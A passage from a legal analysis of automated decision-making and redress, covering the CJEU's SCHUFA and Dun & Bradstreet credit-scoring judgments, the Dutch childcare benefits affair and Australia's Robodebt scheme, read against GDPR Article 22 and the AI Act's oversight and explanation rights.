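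SCHUFA's position has some intuitive appeal, since a surveyor who values a house does not refuse the mortgage. But in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the first judgment to interpret Article 22 according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the judges found that all the conditions of Article 22(1) were met:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the term, but its recitals include "a measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
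- **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The CJEU also pointed out that the opposite answer would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic, because it had made no decision. The bank might have to, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

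Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA's only possible basis in German law was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was enough, because the section regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it was.

### When a bank employee makes the formal decision

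The CJEU based its ruling on how strongly TeamBank relied on the score and did not examine whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. A bank therefore cannot keep the score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee sign each refusal.

How much a bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply is less clear. The finding about "almost all cases" describes a pattern across many applications. If a bank's employees often studied the files of people with low scores and lent to a quarter of them, the score would be less decisive and Article 22 might not apply. But an applicant knows only about her own refusal and cannot easily tell how much the bank relies on scores in other cases.

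German courts have reached different conclusions. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred in March 2025 from banks' letters and the score's commercial use that the score played a determining role, but accepted that it need not be the only reason for a refusal. A few days later, a Munich court, LG München II (2025), dismissed a similar claim because it saw no automated decision. In OQ's own case, TeamBank argued that it also checked income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the Wiesbaden court was not persuaded, reasoning that a lender that commissions a special scorecard for one product is bound to give it considerable weight.

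Under the ruling, if the agency's score is the decision, the applicant's right to human intervention is against the agency. A SCHUFA employee could correct the score but not grant the loan, so the applicant would have to go back to the bank and hope that it reconsiders. The applicant who wants a car loan is in a simpler position if her bank produces its own score, because the bank then has both the information and the power to lend. The CJEU's argument about a gap in protection does not apply to that situation, but its broad reading of "decision" probably does.

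### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in October 2019.

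That judgment became final, but CK still did not get her explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the judgment. CK challenged the City Council's decision before the Vienna Administrative Court.

The Vienna court found signs that the agency had given CK untrue information. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, but the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be trusted with 10 euros a month. A court-appointed expert listed what CK would need to understand the result: the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check the accuracy of this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the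 same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex its model, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either.

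The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might say, for example, that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This is easy to understand, and she would notice at once if the agency had her address wrong. But she could not judge from it whether the model should penalise people who have recently moved, because she would need to compare her result with other people's. The expert's list of scores could have helped her make that comparison.

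### Who decides what is a trade secret

The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data can limit an explanation, but not that they can justify refusing all information. An agency that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

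This solution takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. An authority could also look for systematic errors by examining the scores of thousands of customers without revealing them to CK. But somebody probably has to complain or sue first. A customer who only writes to the credit agency still depends on the agency's view of what is secret.

According to PPC Land, the Wiesbaden court's later judgment in OQ's case allows SCHUFA to withhold its formula, the exact coefficients and the composition of its comparison groups. But SCHUFA must say which data it used, whether OQ's neighbourhood played a part, and why those data help to predict repayment. It must also rank the factors by influence and explain how changes to them would alter the score.

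### How long the explanations took

| | SCHUFA (OQ) | Dun & Bradstreet (CK) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the contract | July 2018 | Before October 2019 |
| Decision of the data protection authority | June 2020, against her | Before October 2019, for her |
| National court finds the explanation insufficient | November 2025 | October 2019 |
| National court refers questions to the CJEU | October 2021 | February 2022 |
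| CJEU judgment | 7 December 2023 | 27 February 2025 |

OQ made her request more than seven years before a court found that SCHUFA owed her a better answer. (PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November 2025, while IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, gives 19 December, the date of the court's press release.) The court required the commissioner of Hesse to act against SCHUFA but let him choose how. It did not order SCHUFA to answer OQ, and it allowed an appeal. CK won much earlier, but more than five years after winning she was still in court over the same explanation.

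Some of the delay came from courts suspending one case to wait for another. The CJEU suspended CK's case for 14 months because of OQ's. Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) suspended another person's complaint, about the data protection authority's failure to make any decision, until the CJEU had ruled on CK's case.

Because of these rulings, customers who ask now may get an answer sooner. But even a process ten times faster than OQ's would take too long for the applicant whose new job starts in five weeks.

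### What national courts did next

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to draw attention to it. Later that year, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an Austrian court found that a credit agency had wrongly denied making automated decisions. A decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025) went further and found that an automated score called "RiskIndicator" itself breached Article 22(1) as well as the duties to inform the person.

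The German regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score and how heavily, and that trade secrecy was no defence. It also accepted that people can claim compensation for feeling powerless because of opaque scoring.

The highest courts in both countries have since narrowed the right to an explanation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), heard the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in April 2019. He asked the agency for information in April 2021, and the lower court upheld his claim because companies could use such scores to refuse customers payment by invoice or instalments. In June 2026, more than five years after his request, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside, leaving him still without a final answer. It held that this possibility was not enough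 and that the lower court had not established that anyone had made a decision about him based on the score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on 21 October 2026, setting aside four judgments against SCHUFA. The cases must be heard again in Dresden, according to *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (n-tv, 2026). *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary by a lawyer, explains that the Dresden court had required SCHUFA to disclose its weightings almost without conditions. The Federal Court grants this more detailed information only to people for whom the score had noticeable consequences, such as a refused contract. SCHUFA therefore owes no additional information for now, but consumers have a better chance of proving their case, as *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) also points out. If a refusal comes shortly after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that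 the score caused it.

This presumption helps applicants, who cannot see how a bank makes its decisions. But Hubrig objects that the ruling turns the right of access into a way to limit damage after the event. That criticism seems fair. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year cannot yet find out how the agency weights her data, and a borrower whom the score overrates has no refusal on which to base a request. Both can still request the data itself, because Article 15 gives access to personal data whether or not there has been an automated decision. The applicant could therefore discover a namesake's debt wrongly recorded in her file before she applies, and have it removed.

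### Changes to the law

A new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. While it was being prepared, the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to plans to exclude whole categories of data from scoring, arguing that a score can become less accurate if an agency has to ignore relevant data and has nothing to replace it with. This is plausible, but using a factor can improve accuracy on average and still be unfair to some applicants, as the parental leave example shows.

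The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in November 2025. The Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter* (2025) predicted that the Council and Parliament would negotiate over the whole package for at least two to three years. If so, the current Article 22 may well still apply when the bank refuses the car loan in 2028.

The CJEU has added little on explanations under the AI Act, having rejected the second Bulgarian request as inadmissible.

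### How Article 86(3) makes the AI Act yield

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The analysis therefore starts with what the person can demand under the GDPR and then considers whether Article 86 adds anything. The table assumes that the other conditions of Article 86 are met and that the system is not an older, exempt one.

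| Situation | Explanation under the GDPR | What Article 86 can add |
|---|---|---|
| A lender nearly always follows an agency's score | The agency must explain how it produced the score | At most, the role of the score in the lender's procedure |
| An employee weighs the score against other evidence | Probably none under Article 15(1)(h) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
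| An agency has scored someone, but nobody has made a decision | No explanation of the weightings, according to the highest German and Austrian courts | Nothing, because Article 86 also requires a decision |

Because the applicant often can't know how much the lender relied on the score, she would be wise to cite both the GDPR and the AI Act in the same letter. If the lender replies that its employee decided independently, this weakens her claim under the GDPR but strengthens her claim under Article 86 of the AI Act.

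Consumer credit law further limits the role of Article 86 for loans, but it often will not cover a phone contract such as CK's. Article 86 could therefore matter more to a customer like her, provided that an employee had really considered the application.

Under Article 86(3), Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides a right to an explanation, whether or not that right works in practice. CK had such a right under the GDPR throughout the years in which the agency failed to give her an explanation, so Article 86 would probably not have helped her even if it had applied at the time.

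### What the litigation corrected

The courts in these cases ruled on what the agencies had to explain, not on whether anyone should lend to OQ or give CK a phone contract. OQ had also asked SCHUFA to delete data she thought was wrong, but the dispute over the explanation took up most of the seven years. Redress came far too late to remedy the refusals for either woman.

The litigation may have done more to change SCHUFA's practice. In April 2025, two months after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the company announced a new score that consumers can calculate themselves, based on twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. The timing suggests that the litigation contributed, though SCHUFA was also under pressure from privacy groups. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed cases from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026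 and found that some people's scores had fallen with the change of system although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. SCHUFA did not always give them specific reasons when they asked. The cases come only from people who sought advice, so they do not show how common these problems are.

The litigation's clearest effect was on the law. An agency can no longer avoid Article 22 by saying that the bank decides, or decide alone what to withhold as a trade secret. These rules protect many people who will never go to court, but under the German and Austrian rulings of 2026, most of them can use the rules only after being refused something.

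A check before the decision could have helped OQ within a day. An employee who compared her score with her record would have seen that she was in a high-risk category despite having no missed payments, and could have asked why. However, SCHUFA handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, and spending five minutes on each would require more than 3,300 full-time reviewers. Lenders could more realistically review only the applications in which the score conflicts with the payment record, which would have included OQ's.

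## Dutch childcare benefits: reviewers and appeals both failed

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair (*toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back money that many had already spent on childcare. Officials reviewed applications before payment and parents could go to court afterwards, so both human review and redress existed in some form. A scoring model was involved in the affair, but it played no part in many parents' cases.

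### How the model chose applications

Dutch parents who work or study can get back part of their childcare costs, up to 96% if their income is low. The tax authority's benefits office pays an advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the advance. In 2013 the office began using a "risk-classification model" to decide which applications its staff should check.

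Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority's investigation report of July 2020, describes how the model worked:

1. The office trained it on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect, and kept adding new examples.
2. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
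3. Every month the model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score.
4. Employees checked the applications with the highest scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the office's director, not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. The tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013, though the surviving records show it only from March 2016 to October 2018. The authority removed the indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors.

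Foreign parents must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A Canadian with a valid residence permit could therefore get a higher risk score than her Dutch neighbour because of her citizenship, even though it made no difference to her entitlement. The Dutch government argued that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) rightly rejects this, because the model treated people differently according to whether they had Dutch nationality.

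### What the reviewers were not told

An employee who received a selected application could check the details, phone the parent or ask for documents. Payment could be delayed in the meantime. The director said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments at the end of the year. As designed, this was sensible pre-decision review by a person who had the file and the power to approve the benefit.

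But the employees did not know why the model had selected an application, as the tax authority confirmed in writing. They could see a parent's nationality in the file, but not whether it had raised the score. They knew only that the model had rated the application as risky, which is likely to produce automation bias. They also had no specific concern to check, so they could keep looking until they found something wrong.

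According to Amnesty International, an employee could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however minor, and the office could reclaim the full benefit over a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare centre. The office also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, and approving valid applications did not contribute to that target.

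### Parents whom the model did not select

A separate team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), investigated organised fraud from 2013, mostly at childcare agencies. It worked from tips from sources such as the police or health services. According to the tax authority, the model did not select the team's cases, although the team sometimes looked up the scores of parents already under suspicion.

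Nationality mattered here too, without any machine learning. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, using only a database query and a spreadsheet.

The number of checks also suggests that the model accounts for only part of the affair. The data protection authority reports that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications for manual review. If they received 100 a month, they checked about 1,200 a year, or fewer than 9,000 from 2013 to 2019. About 69,500 parents later applied for recognition as victims. The comparison is rough because the office also said that, in principle, it checked every application scoring above 0.8, and there may have been more than 100 of these.

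The same recovery rules applied to parents regardless of how the office had identified them. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach, a parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire advance. If the office had labelled her a fraudster and she owed more than 3,000 euros, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let her pay in instalments. Parents on low incomes often owed the most because they had received the largest advances.

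### A family's route through the appeals

In 2014 the office stopped the benefits of 235 parents after an investigation by the fraud team. It expected them to prove they were entitled to the money but did not tell them what evidence it needed, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. Some had to repay more than 10,000 euros.

In one family's case, the office relied on a 115-euro gap in the payments for 2013. For 2014, it was reclaiming the benefit because, it argued, the family had not paid all its childcare costs. Nextens reports that the Council of State, whose administrative law division is the highest court for these disputes, found that the family could not pay for September to December because the office had suddenly stopped the benefit. In April 2019, about five years after the benefit stopped, the court ordered the office to pay for both years.

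Many other parents could not get far enough to make such an argument. According to Amnesty, when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the office consistently refused to explain. Amnesty also lists inadequate and incorrect information and the obstruction of legal procedures among the causes of the affair. Access to files was still a problem in March 2026, when the government reported to parliament on its progress in giving parents their files, in a letter republished by 1848.nl.

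The highest court usually applied the same rule to parents who did reach it. In a review of its case law, the Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the Council of State's administrative law division, acknowledges that it accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 to October 2019. Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik (2019) comment on a typical case from this period. A mother had used after-school care for her two daughters in 2014, and the office made its final decision about that year in November 2016. In July 2018 the court held that reclaiming the money did not interfere with her right to family life.

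### The Council of State changes course

On 23 October 2019 the court issued two rulings that abandoned its earlier approach. If a parent had paid only part of her share, the office could now award part of the benefit. It also had to weigh the parent's interests before reclaiming money. In an example from a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a parent who owed 9,500 euros under the old approach owed at most 450 under the new one.

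The legislature had not changed the law. According to the government's letter, the court found that the existing rules already allowed the office this leeway. Van Ettekoven, a senior judge at the Council of State, attributes the old approach to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He concedes that the court stayed in its "strict groove" for too long and could have helped correct the failure earlier.

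In the ruling on which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) comment, the court said that the large number of appeals over the years had revealed how serious the financial consequences were. The appeals therefore eventually corrected a systematic error, but only after the court had turned down many of the parents who brought them.

The correction also had gaps. The office applied its new policy retroactively, but only back to 23 October 2019, the day of the rulings. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) report that in September 2020 the court still allowed no exceptions to one condition in the childcare law. In June 2022 the court found another full recovery disproportionate.

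### Who exposed the affair

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the families and recommended a solution, then had to repeat the recommendation in 2019. Journalists at RTL and Trouw jointly investigated the affair, including the use of applicants' second nationality. Amnesty also credits parents, lawyers, politicians and whistle-blowers with raising the alarm. A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

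The data protection authority's investigation began with a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office was recording the second nationality of Dutch applicants. In July 2017 the tax authority denied having such data and said it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The office's director admitted in April 2019 that this answer had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator inspected the office's systems that month, two years after the tip.

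It found three unlawful uses of nationality:

- The office kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need.
- It used nationality in the risk-classification model, although a less intrusive method was available.
- It used nationality in investigations of organised fraud without showing that this was necessary.

The regulator also considered the second and third uses discriminatory. It fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, 2.75 million euros, according to Computable. The fine went to the state, so parents had to seek compensation elsewhere.

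This case supports the broad right to complain in Article 85, because parents could not see the scorecard or the fraud team's spreadsheets. But it shows how long a regulator can take when the organisation under investigation gives it a false answer.

### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised every wrongly accused parent at least 30,000 euros. Registration closed at the end of 2023, and by March 2026 the government had finished the individual assessments. According to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government first rejected and later recognised 14,805 parents.

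It also made mistakes in the other direction. Officials wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to seven sources of the newspaper NRC cited in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). These parents received at least 30,000 euros each, a total of at least 600 million euros, which the finance ministry is not reclaiming. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for people the office had actually wronged. The number of recognised victims is therefore a poor measure of how many parents were wronged.

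The budget is approaching 12 billion euros, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is roughly 170,000 euros per parent who applied, although not all of it goes to parents. Thousands of objections are still open, and the government hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

The slowest part is compensation for losses beyond the standard amount. Parents can use a government website, where they can get an offer within a month, or tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need at least 675 to meet the government's target. The government could presumably speed this up by steering parents to the website, but parents whom officials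 refused to hear for years may have good reasons to want a conversation.

Money cannot repair some of the harm. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) described a family of recognised victims whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. The government had promised to reassess the files of all affected families whose children had gone into care, but is not doing so for now.

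Some children are now seeking redress themselves. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother, and that it could have foreseen that years of debt recovery would harm them. The judgment is interim and concerns one family, but the court took a far broader view of the harm than the Council of State did in 2018.

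### What Article 14 oversight would have had to see

The AI Act did not exist when the office introduced the model. Today the model would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The office could hardly rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks in Article 6(3), because that exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

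The office's employees already had one of the powers in Article 14, because they could disregard the score and approve the application. But they lacked the information to interpret the score. If the screen had shown "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a high score, a conscientious employee could have discounted the score, and somebody might have asked whether using citizenship was legal.

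As with the parental leave example, the wider pattern would have been visible only across many files. Overseers would have needed to compare:

- the share of non-Dutch parents among the selected applications and among all applicants;
- the error rate in selected applications and in a random sample;
- the amount the office reclaimed and the size of the parent's actual mistake.

The random sample matters because the model learned from applications that staff had classed as incorrect. If staff checked foreign parents more closely and so found more mistakes, these new examples could have taught the model to select more foreign parents, and its predictions would then have seemed accurate.

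The office reviewed the model and removed the citizenship indicator in 2018 as a result. But it was testing whether the indicator predicted errors, and it kept the indicator for as long as it appeared to do so. Under the kind of oversight Article 14 intends, the overseers would also have had to ask whether using the indicator was fair. They would have needed enough independence to raise that question in an office that had to recover money, and Article 26(2) only partly secures that independence.

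### What an Article 86 explanation would have revealed

A parent selected by the model could have learned that a system had scored her application and that her citizenship had counted against her. This would have given her grounds for a discrimination complaint years before the regulator's report. She could have complained even if she had made a mistake in her application, because a Dutch parent who made the same mistake might not have been checked.

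The office might have objected that it reclaimed her money because of an unpaid bill, not because of the score. This objection is serious because Article 86 covers only decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output. Her best reply would have been that the selection delayed her payments. If a court had accepted the delay as a separate decision with a significant effect, the office would have had to explain it. Otherwise, she would have had to argue that the score materially influenced the recovery, which would have been harder if the bill was in fact unpaid.

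The 235 parents whose benefits stopped in 2014 would have gained little from Article 86, because a fraud team had investigated them and the model had not selected them. They needed to know which document was missing or that the office thought they were 115 euros short. Dutch administrative law already required authorities to give reasons for their decisions, and the office ignored that duty. It might also have ignored a new right to an explanation.

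### A harsh rule applied correctly

Suppose the model had never used citizenship, and a well-trained employee had correctly found that a parent paid 115 euros too little. Until October 2019, she would still have had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the employee had phoned her to confirm the amount and explained the decision in plain language. Neither Article 14 nor Article 86 would have helped her, because the system's output and the employee's findings were both factually correct.

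The legislature was not solely to blame for this, because the Council of State later reached a milder result under the same law. The office could have tested a proportionate approach before 2019, although eight years of court rulings had supported its existing one. An individual employee could not realistically have done so, and a duty to oversee an AI system would not have given the employee that power.

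Oversight in the broad sense might still have brought the change sooner. The court learned of the consequences gradually, from parents who had the strength and money to appeal. The office had records of every recovery from the start and could have counted how often a small shortfall led to a debt of thousands of euros. But Article 14 concerns the risks of using an AI system, so it would not have required the office to count debts that arose without one.

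## Australia's Robodebt: correction left to the person affected

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients of owing it money. The scheme began in 2015, and the government abandoned its central calculation in November 2019. In July 2023, a public inquiry called the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the calculation, as used in the scheme, was inaccurate and unlawful.

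The scheme used no machine learning. The system mainly compared two sets of records and divided a number by 26, so it would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes automation more broadly as the use of data to create "digital defaults for decisions", with or without AI, and in this scheme the default was a debt. Dutch officials had looked at the applications their model selected, but the Australian government removed most of its officials' checks and left recipients to disprove the debt. The case therefore tests fairly directly whether redress can replace review before a decision.

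### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he is earning nothing.

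| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefits | 1,000 dollars | 500 dollars |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | 0 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Whole year | 13,000 dollars | 13,000 dollars |

The annual total is right, but averaging makes it look as if he hid 500 dollars a fortnight while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars, the department calculates that it overpaid him by 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in all, although he owes nothing. Averaging also understates his income in the fortnights he worked, but this doesn't help him because he received no benefits then for the department to recalculate.

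Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, says averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed that the average matched the person's actual income. But many recipients had irregular work. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. This was a clear warning, although the figure does not measure how large the differences were.

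### The checks before and after automation

Before the scheme, data matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of those with the highest risk. They seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. The scheme changed who had to find the evidence:

| | Before July 2015 | Online system, from July 2016 | After the changes of early 2017 |
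|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked into the discrepancy | An official | The recipient, online | The recipient, with more help from staff |
| Who had to establish the fortnightly income | Mainly the department | The recipient | The recipient |
| What happened if nobody did | Officials seldom averaged | The system averaged | The department averaged after a manual step |

In the year between the first two columns, staff still handled the cases by hand, but they used averaging far more than before.

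The department wrote to recipients and asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the warehouse worker did not reply, perhaps because he had moved and never received the letter, the department averaged his income. The same could happen if he replied but no longer had his payslips. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, and his former employer might have closed since then. The department could use its legal powers to obtain payroll records, but the scheme did not depend on those powers.

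The department knew from a 2015 test that many people would not reply. About 60% of the 2,600 recipients in the test did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but it did not go to her, according to the Attorney-General's Department. From 2017/18 to 2019/20, the department used averaging in between 52% and 66% of debts.

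In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The Royal Commission considered the earlier removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. But adding a manual step did not stop the unlawful debts, because the rule still allowed averaging. A useful check would have required the official to obtain the fortnightly figures or drop the debt.

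Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate debts properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, and the Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor had the kind of understanding that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to give overseers, but she had no power to stop the system.

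### The department's reasons for the design

The department had a real problem, since it found far more discrepancies than its staff could investigate. The government also wanted savings, and budgeted for 4.77 billion dollars from the scheme. Officials gave several reasons why averaging was acceptable, and the Royal Commission rejected the legal ones:

- They said the department had always averaged income. In fact it had done so seldom, and usually with other information that supported the result.
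- They relied on a section of the Social Security Act that permits averaging. It does so only in specific circumstances, which the scheme ignored.
- They called averaging a "last resort" for people who had been given a chance to provide their real figures. The Royal Commission considered the distinction artificial, because averaged data alone could not prove a debt at any stage.
- In 2018 the department's chief lawyer said that decision-makers may rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission replied that the evidence must actually be able to support the decision.

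Officials also promoted the scheme as a way to spare employers the work of supplying records. This benefited employers, but it moved the work to people much less able to do it.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to ministers. The Royal Commission found that this was likely to mislead Cabinet members who did not know the proposal's history.

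The department later defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once the review was complete. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Both sides used a poor measure, because it counted a debt created by averaging as a success even if the person owed nothing, so the 80% would have included the warehouse worker's 2,600 dollars.

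The scheme was meant to save money, but the Royal Commission estimated that it saved 406 million dollars and cost 971 million, a net loss of 565 million.

### Internal reviews and tribunal rulings

A recipient who disputed a debt could first ask the department for an internal review. But the Royal Commission heard that recipients found the department's processes for raising debts bewildering and could not navigate them. Internal reviewers were also unlikely to question averaging itself, because the department maintained that the method was lawful. Some recipients had to make repayments while they contested the debt.

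Recipients could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside the department's decision. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he found that recipients did not have to provide payslips to avoid being charged with a debt. He directed the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

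Carney made four more rulings against the scheme that year, and other members reached similar results. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's count:

- In 431 cases, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging.
- In 114 cases, it accepted averaging, but without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

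Recipients won 431 of these 545 cases, or about four-fifths. But that is only about one win for every thousand people the government billed, so the tribunal corrected very few of the debts, even though it usually reached the right result.

### Why the department could carry on

The department could have appealed against the rulings or changed its method, but it did neither, as a minister in the next government complained in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. It accepted that the individual debts were gone and kept averaging other people's income.

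The tribunal's structure made this possible. Its first-level hearings were private, and it did not publish the decisions. A ruling would become public only if the case was appealed to the second level. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, so the department alone decided whether the reasoning in those cases became public. In 2018 one of its lawyers noted that an appeal would expose the question of legality and undermine the "whole approach" of the online phase. The Department of Social Services discontinued the appeal in that case.

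Other recipients therefore could not cite the rulings, and the department did not tell tribunal members about them. It then treated the disagreement between members as a reason to reject the rulings it disliked. In an interview with the University of Sydney (2023), Carney called this "gaming" administrative and judicial review.

According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the department's appeals manager gave a more ordinary explanation, telling the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is a fair point about tribunal decisions in general, but by May 2017 the department had a document summarising the cases on the online system, including Carney's first ruling, and she had sent it to the chief lawyer. Neither she nor the chief lawyer had the legality of the whole scheme reconsidered.

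People also complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in early 2017. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then gave it to him with a false account of how the scheme had changed. His report did not settle whether averaging was lawful, but both departments cited it to defend the scheme. In March 2019 the head of the Department of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a second report. As in the Dutch affair, the organisation under investigation misled the body overseeing it.

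### The Federal Court cases

Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. Madeleine Masterton filed her case on 4 February, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission found that the government used its powers to try to avoid a ruling on averaging, although its lawyers had advised in March that Masterton had good prospects of success.

This tactic exploits a weakness of individual redress. A court decides the dispute in front of it, so an agency that cancels the debt can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Cancelling the debt gives the recipient what she needs, but the agency can keep using the method on everyone else.

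Deanna Amato filed a second case on 6 June. On 24 September the department received an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, which left it without a properly arguable defence. The responsible minister did not learn of the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and that month the government agreed to court orders declaring the method unlawful.

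The Royal Commission concluded that individual recourse to review "could make no impression" on such a large systemic failure. This is right about the tribunal but slightly too strong about redress as a whole, because Amato's case was also an individual challenge and it helped to end averaging. Her case was public, and the government could not treat a Federal Court ruling as one member's opinion. An article Carney published in 2018, together with another tribunal ruling, prompted officials to seek outside legal advice. The advice found the method impermissible, but officials left it in draft and did not act on it.

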